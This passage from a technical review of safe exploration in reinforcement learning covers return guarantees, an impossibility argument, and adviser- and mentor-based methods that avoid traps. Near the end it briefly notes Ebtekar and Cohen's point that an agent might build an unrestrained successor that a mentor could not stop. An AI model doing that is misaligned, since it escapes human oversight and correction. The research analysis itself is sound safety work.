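Both proved guarantees of return depend on smoothness assumptions. Prajapat and colleagues need the bound $B$ and the constants $L$ and $L_w$, while Brogat-Motte and colleagues need bounds on the norms of the safety and reset functions to set their confidence factors.

Overestimating such a bound is safe. In the one-measurement example, raising $B$ from 1 to 10 roughly triples the band's width, from 4.7 to 13.7 standard deviations. An underestimate can invalidate the certificates, as can a Lipschitz constant that is too low. Brogat-Motte and colleagues suggest that future methods could start with a guess and double it when necessary during learning. A safety guarantee, however, requires the first guess to be large enough, because an accident could be the first evidence that it is too small.

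The kernel matters as much as the bound. The theorem assumes that the kernel's parameters are correct from the start, but in the pendulum test the agent fitted them to its measurements. If the fitted kernel makes distant points look more closely related than they are, the band will be too narrow where the agent has no data. The dynamics can also jump, as when a wheel rolls from asphalt onto ice or a foot hits the ground, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave such abrupt dynamics to future work. Dyna-SAuR handled the walker's contacts without a smoothness constant, but it has no comparable theorem.

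The methods differ more in what they require at the start. Prajapat and colleagues need a region where the agent can stay and move about under every plausible model. They suggest constructing it around a resting state by sampling models and finding one energy-like function that decreases under all of them. Brogat-Motte and colleagues can begin with a single control, and even a run of length zero, since a system that has not moved is still where it started. The agent can then lengthen its runs gradually because the probabilities change smoothly with time. How far it may go at each extension depends entirely on the assumed smoothness, so an agent that starts with almost no safe set relies on that assumption from its first move.

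## When no new action can be certified: pessimism and asking for help

An agent that takes an action only if it could return afterwards in every plausible model may never try anything new. If an untried action leads to a trap in one plausible model, and nothing the agent can safely do provides evidence about that model, the agent can never take the action, even if it is harmless. An agent that takes it anyway may never be able to return.

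### Two models that safe experience cannot separate

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1/2 per step at home, where there is a door it has never opened. In model 1, the door leads to a garden, where the agent earns 1 per step and can return home. In model 2, the door leads to a trap, where the agent earns nothing. The models are otherwise identical.

While the door stays shut, both models give the same probability to everything the agent might observe, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. Confidence sets don't help either. If a set contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$, whichever model is true, then it contains both models with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Waiting longer therefore doesn't let the agent certify opening the door.

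Let $q$ be the probability that the agent opens the door in the first half of a run of $T$ steps. This probability is the same in both models because the agent can base its decision only on what it has seen.

- In model 2, an agent that opens the door this early spends at least $T/2$ steps in the trap. Compared with staying at home, it loses at least $qT/4$ on average.
- In model 1, an agent that does not open the door this early misses the garden for at least $T/2$ steps. Compared with opening the door at once, it loses at least $(1-q)T/4$ on average.

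Either $q$ or $1-q$ is at least 1/2, so the average loss is at least $T/8$ in one of the models. No strategy, random or deterministic, makes the loss per step approach zero in both models. The "Heaven or Hell" problem is even harder, because the agent there cannot choose to stay at home.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that explore enough to eventually become optimal in any environment of a very general class. They show that, unless the environment at some point offers near-maximal reward forever, such an agent eventually makes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either happen or become impossible to bring about.

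An agent acting alone therefore needs prior knowledge that links safe experience to untried actions, such as an analogy or a Lipschitz constant. If it knew that the door leads to the same kind of place as another door it can safely open, it could tell the two models apart.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain, for a reward of zero, or commit, for a reward that is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. An agent that always commits on the first input can have infinite expected regret. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and no algorithm achieves regret that grows more slowly than time. But when the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, an agent that commits only where an error cannot be catastrophic does achieve regret that grows more slowly than time.

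### Delegating to an adviser

The alternative is to get the missing information from someone who already has it. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, lets the agent delegate any decision to an adviser, who then acts in its place. The adviser must meet two conditions:

- It never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run. Kosoy calls a state where such a loss has become permanent a trap, whether or not the agent could get home from it.
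- In every state, it takes an optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$.

The agent has a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, each consisting of a transition model and a policy that the adviser might be following. It draws a hypothesis from its belief and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks that, under every hypothesis still on the list, the adviser might take that action. If the check fails, the agent delegates to the adviser, unless it has just dropped the hypothesis it was following and can find another action that passes. Every hypothesis pairs a model with an adviser who avoids that model's traps, so an action that passes is safe in all the remaining models. This is again a worst-case certificate, but it comes from knowledge of the adviser.

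Suppose that the adviser opens the door one time in twenty in model 1 and never opens it in model 2. The agent starts out considering the two models equally likely. Whenever it draws model 1, it wants to open the door, but the adviser would never do so in model 2, so the agent delegates to the adviser. If the adviser opens the door, model 2 is false and the agent can use the door freely from then on. If the adviser leaves it shut 90 times, the probability of model 1 falls to about 0.0098.

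The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$. With $\eta=0.01$, it would now drop model 1 and stay at home. Without such a threshold, a far-fetched hypothesis could keep it delegating forever. But the agent may drop the true hypothesis and then enter a trap. With $N$ hypotheses, the probability of dropping the true one, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most $\eta(N-1)$, which is 0.9 per cent for $N=10$ and $\eta=0.001$.

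Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, even though the adviser may rarely act optimally. Making the agent's planning horizon 10,000 times longer reduces the bound on average regret per step to a tenth of its previous value, while the bound on the number of delegations grows only tenfold. The proof requires finite sets of hypotheses, states and actions.

### A mentor for states never seen before

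Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states. Their agent starts without a model of its environment and never observes a reward. At each step it may ask a mentor, who shows the action they would take in the current state. The mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class and need not be optimal.

The agent can use old advice in new states because of an assumption called local generalization:

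$$\lVert P(s,\pi^m(s))-P(s,\pi^m(s'))\rVert_{TV}\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

Here $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in state $s$, and TV stands for total variation distance. If the agent is in $s$ and does what the mentor would do in a nearby state $s'$, the probabilities of what follows change by at most $L$ times the distance between $s$ and $s'$. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should nearly always suit a 3.1 mm spot. The agent does not need to know $L$, but it must be able to measure the distance from its current state to the states where it has already asked for help.

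The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. *From constant feedback to occasional feedback.* Standard algorithms can learn to predict the mentor's action if they see the correct answer after every prediction. One of them gives each candidate policy a weight and divides it by $e$ whenever the policy is wrong. To save questions, the agent asks at random, on average $k$ times in $T$ steps, and trains the predictor only on those answers. This multiplies the bound on errors for $k$ steps by $T/k$.

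2. *From prediction to avoiding catastrophe.* The agent follows a prediction only if the mentor once chose the same action in a state at most $\varepsilon$ away. Otherwise it asks and does what the mentor does. A wrong prediction can then raise the probability of catastrophe by at most $L\varepsilon$, because the mentor chose that action close by. The total added risk is at most $L\varepsilon$ times the expected number of errors.

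3. *From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.* The algorithm stays the same. "Catastrophe" in the second step can mean any harmful event whose probability obeys local generalization, including a move to the wrong set of states. The bound therefore also limits how far the agent's distribution over states can fall short of the mentor's. An agent that visits much the same states and mostly acts alike earns nearly as much.

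If $n$ numbers describe a state, Plaut and colleagues set $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$. For $n=1$ and $T=10{,}000$ steps, the agent asks for help at random about 1,000 times and counts a state as familiar if it lies within 0.01 of a suitable earlier one. Sometimes the agent asks about an unfamiliar state even though its prediction was right. Any two such states with the same action are more than 0.01 apart, so on a line of length 1 there can be at most 100 of these requests per action.

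The earlier *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) dealt only with the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The later paper adds reward and compares the agent with a separate run of the mentor from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, every step the agent spends there counts against it.

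The bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. This is slower than $T$, so the loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero. The totals may still grow without limit, so the agent may never stop asking. Ignoring constants, the bound on questions for $n=1$ is 10 per cent of steps in a run of 10,000 steps and 1 per cent in a run of 100 million. For $n=10$, it is still 43 per cent after 100 million steps.

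Even with a mentor, avoiding catastrophe requires prior structure. Plaut and colleagues cite a proof from the earlier paper that it is impossible without local generalization. They also assume either that chance spreads the next state over many possibilities or that the mentor's rule belongs to a very restricted class. That class excludes even rules of the form "act if the reading exceeds a threshold", so the theorem covers few deterministic environments. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is itself an open problem.

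### Pessimism over the most probable models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Their agent has a belief over a countable list of world-models, each of which may depend on the entire history. At every step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the belief.
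2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward over these models is highest. This lowest value is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and computes what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor acts instead.

The first two steps are worst-case planning over a credible set. The agent needs the third because pessimism alone would discourage it from exploring.

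The safety proof uses the impossibility argument to the agent's advantage. For any event $E$ that has never happened, such as opening the door, there is an environment $\mu_E$ that behaves exactly like the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward ever after. No observation made before $E$ can distinguish the two, so until then the ratio of the agent's belief in $\mu_E$ to its belief in $\mu$ stays at its initial value. If $\beta$ is close enough to one, $\mu_E$ remains among the models the agent plans for. Every plan that starts with $E$ then has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent either does something else or lets the mentor act.

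The probability that the agent causes $E$ before the mentor does is at most $(1-\beta)/w(\mu_E)$, where $w(\mu_E)$ is the twin's initial probability. If $w(\mu_E)$ is 0.001, the agent needs $\beta=0.99999$ to guarantee a risk of at most 1 per cent. At $\beta=0.95$, the bound is 50, which guarantees nothing. A program must be able to recognise $E$ within certain limits on time and memory, but the designer does not have to know what $E$ is.

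Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both on the agent's lists, and that real rewards never fall below some positive number. The mentor has to choose safely but need not recognise danger, which is less demanding than a supervisor's job of blocking bad actions. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2, the agent comes to prefer the first. They give no rate for this improvement, and the calculation is intractable except for very simple lists of models.

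Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain rates with a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's belief allows for rewards as low as $-L$. The agent maximises its average reward over the belief, and a mentor takes over whenever the highest value it expects is $-1$ or less. If the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ for ever, this value is at most

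$$1-(L+1)\,p .$$

With $L=999$, a probability of 0.2 per cent is enough for the agent to call the mentor. A mentor also takes over at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, so that the agent can learn from several mentors. The agent's prospects come close to or exceed those of the best mentor in the same position on all but slightly more than $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps.

If $L$ is large enough, the agent never causes an event $E$ before a mentor does. The required $L$ doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises $E$. But no computer can run this agent exactly, and its caution also keeps it from doing beneficial new things that the mentors could never achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without these restraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

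### Keeping a way home

None of the four methods has a home set, but their guarantees still limit the chance of entering a state from which home is unreachable, which is what "trap" means for return. The table assumes that the helper never enters such a state.

| Method | Reward compared with | Chance that the agent enters a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | the optimal policy | small, if losing the way home also costs long-term reward |
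| Cohen and Hutter | the mentor, from the agent's current position | as small as desired, for traps that a program can recognise within the set limits |
| Plaut and colleagues | a separate run of the mentor | approaches zero as the planned run gets longer |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | the best mentor, from the agent's current position | zero, for traps that a short program can recognise |

The condition in the first row matters because a one-way door into an equally rewarding region is harmless by Kosoy's definition. A designer could give rewards only at home, but then the agent would have no reason to leave. In the second and fourth rows, the protection comes from separate safety theorems. Comparing rewards offers no protection by itself, because the comparison starts from wherever the agent already is.

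Avoiding traps is also a weaker guarantee than robust reversibility. As in the two-door room, a way home may exist that the agent cannot identify, so it may depend on the helper to get back. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor takes over in situations that other policies have created. For example, someone who would never have driven down a slope may not know how to get back up.

The method of Plaut and colleagues gives the most direct result about return, because its bound applies to every set of states, including the home set. If the mentor would certainly be home at some step of the run, the agent is home at that step with probability at least $1-R$, where $R$ is of order

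$$L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}\,(d\ln T+1/\sigma).$$

Here $d$ measures the complexity of the policy class, and $\sigma$ measures how much the next state varies by chance. With $n=L=d=1$, a hidden constant of 1 and the $\sigma$ term left out, $R$ is 0.92 for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.18 for 100 million. With $n=10$, $R$ falls below 1 only when the run reaches about $10^{44}$ steps.
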